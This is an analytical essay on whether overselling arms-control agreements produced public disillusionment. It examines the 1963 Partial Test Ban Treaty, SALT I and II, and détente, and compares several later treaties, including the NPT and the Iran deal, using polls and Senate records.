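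The four safeguards committed the government to keep developing weapons even if the public relaxed. They protected the weapons programme from the effects of euphoria, but none of them would have made the public more vigilant. The Democrat and Chronicle (1963) reported that the Senate's Preparedness subcommittee had demanded a "detailed blueprint" for carrying out the safeguards.

The United States had resumed underground testing in September 1961, before the safeguards were adopted. But once they were in place, any later president who wanted to slow the testing would have to break a promise that had helped win ratification.

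### The case in the Senate

Senators heard plenty of reasons to vote no at the hearings. TIME's *Defense* reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and missiles, said the treaty was "not in the best interests of the U.S." Edward Teller, one of the developers of the hydrogen bomb, called signing it a mistake and ratifying it an "enormously greater mistake". Another item in TIME's *Defense* coverage reported that even Taylor predicted the Soviet Union would test in secret. LeMay said he would probably have opposed the treaty before the negotiators initialled it, but would now go along with it.

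The treaty's supporters were hardly more enthusiastic than Kennedy. In the debate of 11 September, recorded in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) file, Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the treaty was "in no way a disarmament treaty". Senator Vance Hartke said that it would not end the arms race and that he expected the Soviet Union to break it. He supported it anyway, because less radioactive material in the air would save lives even if the ban lasted only "a day or a week or a month". Hartke's claim was unlikely to lead to disappointment, because even if the Soviet Union had resumed testing after a year, he would still have been right about the benefit of the ban during that year.

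The modest case for the treaty left at least one senator unconvinced. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a Republican from Idaho said he had tried to list the reasons for joining and found very few, most of them heavily qualified. He said he had no trouble learning what the treaty would not do, but found it much harder to establish what it would do. He voted no. His complaint is the one the underselling hypothesis predicts, but he also wanted adequate inspection, so a bolder speech from Kennedy might not have changed his mind.

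Kennedy offered further reassurance about weapons in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), which he wrote to dispel senators' remaining "fears or concerns" about American nuclear defences under the treaty. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, announced that he would vote for the treaty and predicted that the letter would be "extremely helpful" with some colleagues, according to The Press (1963), a New Zealand newspaper. George McGovern, who also supported the treaty, complained that a casual observer might think the Senate was approving it to speed up the arms race.

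On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds it needed. Kennedy's caution did not prevent ratification, but the vote does not show that caution would have been enough without the safeguards. The margin may have been that wide only because the safeguards had won the Chiefs' support. Kennedy also had an advantage that few arms-control treaties have, because he did not need to exaggerate the benefits to people who already wanted the tests to stop. Anti-nuclear activists had campaigned against fallout for years, and Burr and Montford report that the treaty enjoyed wide public approval.

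### Testing after the treaty

The New York Review of Books argued that the treaty had increased testing. The AEC had told the magazine that the United States conducted 98 tests before the treaty and 210 from then until 3 April 1970. But the figure of 98 must be far too low. The AEC's counts of American and Soviet tests from 1945 to 1963 total only 224, whereas Burr and Montford count 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, including British ones, and more than 200 American and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962 alone.

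The later figures are probably too low as well, since neither government announced every test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thought the true number might be up to twice what the AEC announced. Comparing yearly rates gives a better, though still rough, idea of what changed.

| Period | Tests counted | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–58 | American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere | about 39 |
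| 1961–62 | American and Soviet tests | more than 100 |
| August 1963–April 1970 | American and Soviet tests announced by the AEC, including seismic signals from Soviet test sites | about 37 |
| August 1963–April 1970 | The same, if the true number was twice as high | about 74 |

Whether Kennedy was right that the treaty would "radically reduce" testing depends on what would have happened without it. Testing fell compared with 1961–62, but those years followed a moratorium of almost three years, and both governments had tests waiting. Compared with the 1950s, the rate stayed about the same or nearly doubled. The location of the tests clearly changed. The AEC knew of only one Soviet underground test before the treaty, and afterwards both superpowers tested only underground.

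The treaty also did not slow the development of weapons or the build-up of missiles. By 1968 the United States was conducting underground tests with the force of a million tons of TNT or more. According to The New York Review of Books, the United States used underground tests to perfect missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. McNamara told the Senate in August 1963 that the country had more than 500 long-range missiles and planned to have over 1,700 by 1966. The administration had set that goal in 1961, so the safeguards did not cause the build-up.

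McNamara also told senators that the treaty should have no important influence on the military budget, which is evidence against any immediate lulling effect on spending plans. Later budgets are poor evidence either way, because from 1965 the Vietnam War affected military spending far more than the treaty could have.

Kennedy had said that the United States would still prefer a ban on all tests. The major nuclear powers did not sign one until 1996, and as of 2003 neither the United States nor China had ratified it. Burr and Montford conclude that the 1963 treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

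### Was the treaty a delusion?

The strongest part of the magazine's case is that Kennedy left out what his administration planned to do. He had told the public that an unlimited race to test new weapons would leave neither country safer. According to the article, his listeners could not have known that the United States was about to step up its underground testing. Kennedy had called the treaty a victory for mankind rather than for one side, but McNamara told the Senate that it would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority", because underground testing was harder and more expensive for the Soviet Union. The article argues that Khrushchev had nothing to show for his concessions and suggests that this helped bring about his fall in 1964, but it presents the link as the writer's belief and offers little evidence.

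The complaint is partly fair. Kennedy said that underground tests could continue, but listeners could not tell from the word "permits" how many his government intended to carry out. When he spoke in July, he had not yet agreed on the safeguards with the Joint Chiefs. By September he had, and an official who wanted to avoid misleading people would then have told the public about the new testing as plainly as Kennedy told the Senate.

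The article is less fair about the speech itself. It describes Kennedy as addressing the world "with jubilation and hope" and quotes several of his most stirring lines, but leaves out his warnings that the treaty was not the millennium, would not reduce stockpiles and would not end the threat of nuclear war. Kennedy gave these warnings and was still accused of having sold a dream. This is awkward for the disillusionment hypothesis because it suggests that supporters can become disillusioned even when a president has mostly avoided exaggeration. However, one angry article doesn't show how many other people felt the same way.

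The treaty's effect on fallout is the best reply to the charge of delusion. A study completed in 2001 and cited by Burr and Montford tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. After 1963, the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China never signed, and together conducted about 73 more atmospheric tests by 1980, compared with 231 by the three signatories in the six years to 1958. Kennedy's description of the treaty as "a step towards" freeing the world from fallout was fair.

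This success may also have relaxed the public. The New York Review of Books recalled that support for disarmament "evaporated rapidly" once atmospheric testing stopped. Many people had joined the campaign because radioactive strontium had turned up in milk and they feared for their children's health, more than because they worried about an arms race. The article cites no polls, so the size of the change is uncertain. If the article is right, people relaxed mainly because the treaty had dealt with the danger that worried them most, rather than because it had been oversold. Kennedy's warnings about the remaining dangers gave them no comparable reason to stay involved.

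## Whether overselling caused the backlash against SALT and détente

Kennedy was mostly careful about what he claimed for the test ban. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger were less careful in 1972, when they returned from Moscow with the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and announced a new relationship with the Soviet Union. By early 1980 the next treaty, SALT II, had stalled in the Senate, and détente, the easing of relations between the two countries that began in the late 1960s, was over. Critics of overselling cite this case more often than any other.

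Officials did exaggerate, and the results fell short. But the public kept supporting arms control in general, and it turned against SALT II only in 1979, several years after the main disappointments.

### What the 1972 agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements on 26 May 1972. One of them, the ABM Treaty, banned nationwide missile defences but allowed each side two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of its own missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

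The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers for five years. Matthew Oyos reports in *American Diplomacy* that the United States could keep 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines, while the Soviet Union could have 1,608 and 740. Pulcini notes in *The 1972 Moscow Summit* that the agreement required no reductions and did not limit bombers or the number of warheads.

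The agreement did not limit warheads, so both countries could fit their missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile attack several targets. A country could triple its warheads by replacing the single warhead on each missile with three, without adding a launcher or breaking the agreement. In 1972 the United States had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union but more warheads, and the Soviet Union was free to catch up in warheads.

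Kissinger understood this, and in the *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, sent during the trip, he admitted to "a problem about Soviet potential for increasing warheads" and called a ban on MIRVs "unobtainable". He had not always wanted a ban; in 1969, according to the National Security Archive, he told Nixon that it would weaken America's ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack.

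The message also acknowledged a gap in the limits on missile size. The Soviet Union could replace its relatively light SS-11 missiles with a new model. The agreement restricted any enlargement of the silos, but the only warning against a much larger missile was in an American statement that the Soviet side had not accepted.

### What Nixon and Kissinger claimed

Nixon spoke to Congress on 1 June, the day he got home. His staff had been arguing about how to present the summit. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes the diary of H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, in which one adviser calls the summit a "monumental and unassailable triumph" and wants to make the good feeling last six to eight weeks. Nixon complained that the draft speech had no "cheer lines".

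In *Richard Nixon's address to joint session of Congress (June 1, 1972)*, published by Ballotpedia, Nixon said the world had witnessed "the beginning of the end" of the era of nuclear danger that began in 1945, and he closed with a vision of a "high plateau of lasting peace".

Kissinger made further claims during Brezhnev's return visit in June 1973, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. The European history archive CVCE (2003) reproduces the briefing in which he explained the agreement. At a news conference a few days later, on 25 June, Kissinger (1973) described a relationship that was becoming "increasingly difficult to reverse". A reporter asked whether there was anything he had wanted from the summit but didn't get, and he couldn't name anything.

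| Claim | What supported it at the time | Did it go too far? |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon, 1972: the agreements limit offensive and defensive strategic weapons "for the first time" | The texts, which limited launchers and defended sites | No, though he did not mention that warheads had no limit |
| Nixon, 1972: the agreements "forestall a major spiraling of the arms race" | A new and disputed forecast of what the Soviet Union would otherwise build | Yes |
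| Nixon, 1972: the threat of war "has been reduced" | Very little, since the agreements were six days old | Yes |
| Kissinger, 1973: the new agreement obliges both powers "to build a peace that is permanent" | Promises of restraint that nobody could enforce | Yes |
| Kissinger, 1973: a permanent SALT agreement "can and will be negotiated" during 1974 | A deadline that the two leaders had set themselves | Yes, though he also called it a hope |

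The claim that the agreements curbed the arms race depended on a forecast of what the Soviet Union would have built without them. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) told senators in July that this forecast was recent. He said the administration now expected 1,000 more Soviet land-based missiles within five years, after years of official predictions that construction would soon level off. He opposed the agreements and dismissed the claim that they curbed competition as "rhetoric".

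Pulcini goes too far in arguing that the administration failed to explain that SALT would regulate the nuclear competition, not end it. In the same speech, Nixon said he had not brought home "the promise of instant peace", called the Soviet leaders "totally dedicated competitors" and asked Congress to keep up America's defences. The State Department (1972) wrote to Nixon that the Interim Agreement was "limited in scope and time". In a clip published in the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), he tells members of Congress that he is not asking them to take his decision on "blind faith". In 1973 Kissinger reminded reporters that no agreement in history had enforced itself, and the journalist Robert Kleiman reported that Washington seemed to be playing down that year's agreement while Moscow praised it.

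But Kennedy had listed what the test ban would not do, whereas Nixon warned about Soviet intentions and the need for a strong defence. Nixon never told his television audience that either side could add as many warheads as it liked, so a viewer who believed all his warnings could still have been surprised by what happened next.

### The critics' list

On 30 May 1979, less than three weeks before Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published Jeffrey Barlow's *SALT I Revisited*. Barlow listed four arguments from 1972 that he considered discredited and warned that Carter was using them again. Some of the arguments had failed badly, but only some of them had oversold SALT I.

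Barlow first addressed the claim that both governments understood the danger of nuclear war and would therefore show restraint. He quoted Kissinger telling members of Congress on 15 June 1972 that SALT was linked to "a broad understanding about international conduct". Kissinger was overselling, since the evidence for such an understanding was a declaration of principles less than three weeks old. But Barlow also exaggerated the claim by taking it to mean that the Soviet Union saw nuclear danger "exactly as the United States does". Nixon had told Congress that the Soviet leaders remained committed to a hostile ideology and that actions would matter far more than words.

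The prediction that SALT would slow the Soviet build-up was less accurate. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, said in 1972 that the agreements had put the brakes on Soviet missile deployments. Two years later the Soviet Union began deploying the first of four new types of land-based missile, three of which carried MIRVs. Barlow weakened his case by also listing statements that don't belong there. One was a forecast that an American general had labelled "my speculation". Another was by Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, who had said that within five years the Soviet Union would not be able to destroy anything like 95 per cent of America's land-based missiles. Barlow offered no evidence that it could.

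Barlow also included the argument that new American weapons and a follow-on treaty would make up for the agreements' weaknesses. This was hardly overselling, because the condition that Laird and the Joint Chiefs set for their support was public. Laird told senators that the country would have an adequate deterrent if Congress paid for the programmes he had recommended. The United States then failed to do its part. By 1977, Barlow wrote, only one of the three programmes Laird had named, the Trident submarine, was still viable. Carter had cancelled another, the B-1 bomber.

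The most damaging claims concerned cheating. In June 1972 Kissinger said that the Soviet Union would not risk circumventing the agreements, because doing so would "threaten the whole basis of this new relationship". He also said, correctly, that they prohibited converting light missiles into heavy ones, but the two sides had never agreed on what counted as heavy. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing the SS-11 with the SS-19, which was more than 60 per cent larger by volume. Kissinger had admitted in his June briefing that the text left some numbers unspecified, but he had spoken as if the American interpretation were settled.

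The United States then raised the matter with Soviet officials and stayed in the agreement. It also stayed after its own five-year deadline for reaching a fuller agreement passed in 1977 without one. American negotiators had formally warned in May 1972 that missing this deadline could jeopardise the country's "supreme interests". An administration can choose whether to carry out its own warnings, even though it can't control what Moscow builds.

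Barlow's paper is the best evidence that someone used the failed claims of 1972 against the next treaty, but it is poor evidence of disillusionment because the Heritage Foundation, founded in 1973, had never supported SALT I. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading critic of SALT II, was not disillusioned either. On 26 May 1972 he was already predicting that the agreements would lead to "an accelerated technological arms race". The administration's exaggerations gave a useful argument to people who had opposed arms control from the start and so had no expectations to disappoint.

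### From Moscow to Afghanistan

Kissinger had forecast a permanent treaty for 1974, but that November Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed only on an outline, in Vladivostok. According to Oyos, it allowed each side 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The equal numbers followed a demand Jackson had attached to Congress's approval of the Interim Agreement.

Disputes about compliance had begun by then. Barlow accused the Soviet Union of concealing weapons work, testing an air-defence radar as part of a missile defence, and misreporting the dismantling of old launchers. Carter's officials replied that whenever they had raised a concern, the activity had stopped or Moscow had given an acceptable explanation. Barlow called that reply a fiction. A voter judging whether SALT I had worked would have heard two confident and incompatible answers.

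Détente failed more visibly in Angola. Nixon had told Congress in 1972 that both powers were committed to restraint in smaller conflicts, but in late 1975 the Soviet Union sent arms, and Cuba sent troops, to help one side win the country's civil war. In March 1976, while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination, Ford dropped the word "détente" and spoke of "peace through strength" instead. He did not renounce the policy, and he still wanted a SALT II treaty.

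Carter took office in January 1977 hoping for much deeper cuts. Oyos recounts that he made his proposals public before giving them to Soviet leaders, who were used to receiving such proposals in confidence and rejected them all. The talks took another two years, during which the Soviet Union intervened again in Africa, backing Ethiopia in its war with Somalia over the Ogaden region. Carter and Brezhnev finally signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

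### What the polls show

Platt's *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (1982), a RAND Corporation study of why SALT II failed, gives the most useful account of public opinion. In a March 1977 Harris poll, 77 per cent favoured "a new SALT arms control agreement" that would limit nuclear warheads and missiles. In later Harris polls from 1977 to 1979, support stayed between 67 and 80 per cent.

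These figures fit poorly with the disillusionment hypothesis. By March 1977 the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-19, Kissinger's deadline had passed, Cuban troops had fought in Angola and Ford had stopped saying "détente". If these disappointments had turned the public against arms control, support for an agreement should already have been low, but it was 77 per cent. Support might have been higher in 1972, but it could have fallen by at most 23 points.

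Many people also knew too little about SALT to have been let down by it. About a third of respondents in a 1977 Roper poll had never heard of it, and most respondents in a January 1979 CBS/New York Times poll could not say which countries were taking part in the talks. People who had never heard of SALT could still have felt deceived about détente.

Support for SALT II itself did collapse, and most of the fall came in 1979.

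| Poll | Date | In favour | Opposed | Not sure or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News/Associated Press, on "this new SALT agreement" | April 1979 | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| | July 1979 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| | September 1979 | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Gallup, on ratification, "informed" people only | March 1979 | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| | March 1980 | 26% | 26% | 9% |

The Gallup rows add up to 45 and 61 per cent, so the figures are probably shares of everyone interviewed, with the uninformed left out. If so, the informed group grew by 16 points in a year. Support hardly moved, while opposition rose by 17 points, so the people who learned about the treaty during the debate seem mostly to have opposed it. NBC and the Associated Press asked everyone, so many of these people may have said in April that they liked the idea of an agreement and in September that they disliked this one. On this reading,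 voters liked the idea of arms control but turned against the treaty when they heard the details, or heard its opponents describe them. This explanation is only likely, because neither poll followed the same people over time.

The ABC News/Harris survey published in November 1980 is the clearest sign that arms control itself was still popular. In it, 64 per cent agreed with Reagan that "the SALT II treaty should be scrapped" and that new negotiations should begin, but 83 per cent thought it "vital" for the two countries to reach an agreement limiting nuclear arms. As Platt suggests, some people may have been rallying to a president they had just elected, but they were still backing his promise to negotiate a different treaty.

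Americans had become more worried about Soviet power. In July 1978 more people wanted the United States to be as strong as the Soviet Union than wanted it to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 per cent thought it had to be stronger and 43 per cent preferred equality, and by January 1981 the split was 52 to 39. SALT II set equal limits for both countries, so it offered an equality that fewer people wanted. Platt says anti-Soviet feeling grew during the 1970s but gives no poll figures for trust in Moscow.

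The share of people who told Gallup that the country was spending too little on defence rose from 32 per cent in 1978 to 51 per cent in 1981. The lulling hypothesis predicts the opposite. The figure had been only 8 per cent in 1969, but that was three years before the Moscow summit, and Platt connects it with opposition to the Vietnam War.

The policy record gives the lulling hypothesis slightly more support. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs published in Time, Kissinger recalls that the administration raised the defence budget by about 5 per cent after SALT I, but that every new weapon met a string of objections, including that it would jeopardise the SALT talks. He mostly blames Vietnam and Watergate. But *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up.

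### Other explanations for the backlash

Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, blamed Soviet conduct and said that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden". This explanation is convincing for the Senate, where no treaty with Moscow would have won two-thirds of the votes in the weeks after the invasion of Afghanistan. It is less convincing for the public. The Ogaden war ended in 1978, yet 72 per cent favoured the treaty in April 1979. By September, three months before the invasion, more people opposed it than supported it. Gallup found opinion about evenly divided that month and again in March 1980, so the invasion seems to have changed few minds about the treaty.

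Overselling might explain why Soviet conduct in Africa counted against an agreement on missiles. The Interim Agreement did not mention Angola. But Kissinger had told Congress that SALT was part of a wider understanding about how the two powers would behave, so critics could treat Cuban troops in Angola as proof that the whole arrangement had failed. If he had presented SALT only as a limit on launchers between two enemies, the criticism would have had less force.

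I think this is the best argument that overselling did harm, but it has two weaknesses. First, Soviet aggression had already disrupted arms control before any president promised a new relationship. In August 1968 Lyndon Johnson was about to announce the start of the strategic arms talks, but he called off the announcement when Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia. Second, Carter's own officials revived the link between arms control and Soviet behaviour. They sometimes said that SALT was too important to depend on what the Soviets did elsewhere, and sometimes blamed Soviet actions elsewhere for delays in the talks. Brian Atwood, who handled the State Department's relations with Congress, said afterwards that the administration had "inadvertently legitimized the opponents' most telling argument".

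Vietnam and Watergate could have produced much of the same pattern even if no one had exaggerated what SALT would do. Researchers whom Platt cites say support for defence spending grew partly because "the Vietnam trauma" was fading. Watergate forced out the president who had made the grandest claims and damaged trust in government generally. Both events gave Americans in 1978 stronger reasons to doubt what their leaders said about a treaty than Nixon's speech of June 1972 did.

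According to Platt, opponents led by groups such as the Committee on the Present Danger also spent millions of dollars on a campaign between 1977 and 1979. The timing is consistent with the campaign having swayed opinion, since opposition grew fastest just as the text became public and the hearings began. The campaign's main message was that the United States was losing its military lead. Platt quotes the columnist Patrick Buchanan, whose version was that America had "surrendered strategic superiority" and risked Soviet blackmail. Barlow's complaint about broken promises was a smaller part of the case, but nobody measured how much each argument persuaded voters.

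### Carter's errors

Platt thinks all these accounts blame Carter too little. In late 1977 and early 1978 the administration decided to present SALT II as a modest improvement and a step towards a more important SALT III. Platt calls this the "marginalist" approach and contrasts it with Nixon's expansive pitch for SALT I. He argues that the marginalist approach drew attention to the treaty's shortcomings and led senators who favoured arms control, such as George McGovern and William Proxmire, to question whether the treaty was worth supporting. The officials managing SALT worried about overselling it. Platt thought they should have worried about underselling it, and wrote that it was useful "at times [to] purposefully overstate" what an agreement would do to prevent nuclear war.

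The claim that overselling destroyed SALT II therefore fits the history poorly. Nixon had oversold the earlier agreements, which Congress approved, and Carter's administration had mostly undersold SALT II, which failed. Blaming overselling requires arguing that Nixon's exaggerations damaged a different treaty seven years later, under a different president.

Platt's evidence for the underselling hypothesis isn't strong either. The modest approach dominated before the signing in June 1979, and after more than a year of it 72 per cent of the public supported the treaty. Support fell fastest between April and July, as Carter and his senior officials prepared to campaign in earnest. The modest approach may have lost the treaty the support of a few senators, but it does not seem to have reduced public support. Later in the paper, Platt advises more cautiously that a president should present an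 agreement in as reassuring a light "as honesty and prudence will permit".

He also suggests that the wording mattered less than confidence in the negotiators. Polls in 1977 and 1978 found that the biggest influence on attitudes to SALT was low confidence that the American negotiators would protect the country's security. This distrust had surfaced early, when Carter chose Paul Warnke as chief negotiator. Senators who thought Warnke too soft on the Soviet Union turned his confirmation into a fight over SALT, and the Senate approved him by only 58 votes to 40, with six more opponents than it would take to defeat a treaty.

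The administration then made things worse by barring senior Pentagon officials from defending SALT II in public until it was signed. At a closed hearing in October 1977, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance could not answer detailed questions about the American position, and Senator Sam Nunn asked who was in charge of the negotiations. An undecided southern senator told an aide that two technical experts "couldn't sell a prostitute on an Army train" after they had briefed him on the treaty's more obscure provisions.

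Delay made the other mistakes more damaging. Carter said in October 1977 that SALT II might be ready "in a few weeks", but it took another 20 months. Brzezinski later guessed that the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if the two sides had finished it 8 to 12 months sooner.

### Evidence that could settle the question

To separate overselling from the other explanations, a pollster would have had to ask people in 1972 what they expected from SALT, then ask the same people in 1979 what they thought of SALT II. Platt reports no such survey, and his figures on SALT begin only in 1977. If overselling caused the backlash, support should have fallen most among those who had expected the most. Asking opponents for their reasons, and counting how many mentioned promises from 1972 without prompting, would also have helped.

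Western Europe might offer a comparison. People there saw the same Soviet interventions but heard about détente mainly from their own leaders, and they had not been through Watergate or the Vietnam War. A researcher could check whether support for new agreements fell furthest in the countries whose leaders had promised the most.

The best evidence about the Senate would be the reasons given by senators who backed the agreements in 1972 and later opposed SALT II. Platt examines three senators who opposed the treaty, and he doesn't mention disappointment with earlier claims in any of the three cases. Jackson had been a critic from the start. John Glenn, who entered the Senate only in 1974, doubted that the United States could detect cheating, and he waited about eight months for a simple table he had requested on the subject. Howard Baker objected to the terms and wanted to be president, and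 Carter had campaigned for Baker's opponent in 1978.

Paul Nitze is the closest example of a prominent supporter who became disillusioned. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes how he spent Nixon's presidency seeking a deal to limit the growth of nuclear forces. As a member of the SALT delegation, he told the Senate in 1972 that a follow-on treaty should offer a chance to reduce the heaviest Soviet missiles. SALT II did not reduce them, and by then Nitze was a leader of the Committee on the Present Danger and one of the treaty's most effective opponents. He had expected more than he got, but he had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements and knew exactly what they left out, so he can hardly have taken his hopes from Nixon's speech.

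## Six other agreements compared

Critics of overselling cite SALT because Americans turned against the treaty that followed it. But looking only at agreements that ended badly will make overselling seem harmful even if cautiously announced agreements fail just as often. The six agreements below include some that lasted for decades and one that officials described accurately before it collapsed.

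| Agreement | What officials claimed | What the text required | What happened | Opinion and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg–Briand Pact, 1928 | Permanent peace would become much more likely | Renounce war and settle disputes peacefully | Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and world war followed | No polls; national polling began in the mid-1930s |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The danger of nuclear war had fallen significantly | No new nuclear powers, and negotiations on disarmament | Five more countries built nuclear weapons, far fewer than many had feared | 122 governments voted for a stricter treaty in 2017 |
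| INF Treaty, 1987 | A whole class of missiles would disappear, under inspection | The same | Both sides destroyed the missiles; Russia later built a banned one, and the United States left in 2019 | The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 |
| Syrian chemical weapons deal, 2013 | All the weapons had gone | Declare and destroy all chemical weapons | Syria gave up what it had declared, then used sarin in 2017 | Republican support for air strikes rose from 22% to 86% between 2013 and 2017 |
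| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Every path to a bomb was closed | Limits on nuclear work, many for 10 to 15 years, in return for relief from sanctions | The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 | US approval fell from 33% to 21% in two months; Iranian approval fell from about 76% to 42% in four years |
| Singapore statement, 2018 | The nuclear threat was over | North Korea would "work toward" denuclearization | North Korea kept its weapons and built more | The share of Americans naming North Korea as their greatest enemy fell from 51% to 14% in a year |

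### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

The *General Treaty for the Renunciation of War* (1928) is a very short treaty, also known as the Kellogg-Briand Pact after Frank Kellogg, the US Secretary of State, and Aristide Briand, the French foreign minister. In Article I, the parties condemn war and renounce it "as an instrument of national policy". In Article II, which Honest History prints in full, they agree to settle every dispute by "pacific means". Neither article provides for inspections or penalties.

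On 15 January 1929, the day the Senate voted, Coolidge said the pact would "greatly increase the probability of permanent peace" (Coolidge, 1929, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). Nothing in the pact's two articles supported that prediction. Senators approved it by 85 votes to 1, but many expected little from it. Carter Glass of Virginia voted for the pact after telling his colleagues that he was not simple enough to think it worth a postage stamp as a means to permanent peace.

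The claim did not lead the government to neglect the navy. Two weeks later, the president defended a bill to build more cruisers (Coolidge Foundation, 1929). He said the navy had ten modern cruisers, was starting eight larger ones, and would still be within any limit a future conference might set. Congress passed the bill in February.

Germany, Italy and Japan were original signatories of the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and all three went to war within about a decade. Americans did become more isolationist in the 1930s, but Congress mostly blamed bankers and arms makers for drawing the country into the First World War. Kellogg still thought the pact worth invoking when Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, according to Citizendium's *Treaty providing for the renunciation of war*. Prosecutors at Nuremberg and Tokyo later used it as a basis for charging leaders with waging aggressive war. In 1945 the Senate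 approved the much more demanding United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2. A world war had changed many minds by then, but the pact's failure had not permanently turned senators against agreements. Both parties had supported the pact, so partisanship explains little here.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments without nuclear weapons promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire them. In Article VI, all parties undertook "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs website, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). A government could negotiate in good faith for decades under this wording without dismantling any warheads.

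Lyndon Johnson promised more at the signing ceremony on 1 July 1968. In *LBJ's Address and Signing of the Nuclear Non Proliferation Treaty*, he tells representatives of more than 55 nations that "all mankind is reassured" and that the treaty improves everyone's security by "significantly reducing the danger of nuclear war". Johnson was overselling the treaty, which was not yet in force. Time had reported a few weeks earlier that France and China would not sign, and that India, Israel and West Germany might sign reluctantly, if at all.

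Yet the treaty has done well at its main task. US intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Only five more countries built them: Israel, India and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty; South Africa, which gave up its weapons before joining; and North Korea, which joined and then left. George Bunn, one of the treaty's negotiators, estimated in 2004 that 30 to 40 countries would have had nuclear weapons without it. Defense One's *Happy 50th Birthday to the NPT Nuclear Treaty* (2018) quotes his estimate, which no one can check. The political scientist Etel Solingen, cited by the National Security Archive, gives the treaty some credit but thinks rulers' concern for their own political survival may have mattered more.

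The disappointment came from governments without nuclear weapons, not the American public, and some of those governments were unhappy before Johnson spoke. Italian officials complained in 1968 of "second-class status". The joint American and Soviet draft of August 1967 had no article on disarmament, and Roscini notes in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI* that the nuclear powers resisted including one. Governments that had fought for Article VI knew how weak it was, so Johnson's speech is unlikely to have misled them. The nuclear powers raised expectations later through formal promises, such as their "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals.

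The world's nuclear stockpile shrank from nearly 65,000 weapons at the height of the Cold War to 14,465 in 2018, but this did not satisfy governments that had been promised the elimination of nuclear weapons. In July 2017, 122 of them voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, the United Nations reported. The treaty's preamble, reproduced by NuclearBan.US (2020), expresses concern at "the slow pace of nuclear disarmament". Sanders-Zakre's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (2017) reports that the nuclear powers and their allies dismissed the treaty as irrelevant or even dangerous. By the end of November 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

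In this case, disillusionment with the results of one agreement did not reduce support for the next. The governments that felt cheated wrote a stricter treaty, the TPNW. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants described the treaty as a complement to the NPT. South Africa's foreign minister rejected the idea that international tension justified delaying disarmament, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

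None of the last three NPT review conferences, which are held every five years, collapsed over Article VI, so their failures are weaker evidence for the disillusionment hypothesis than they appear. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence and Iran refused to accept it. In 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its forces occupied, and in 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on the Middle East.

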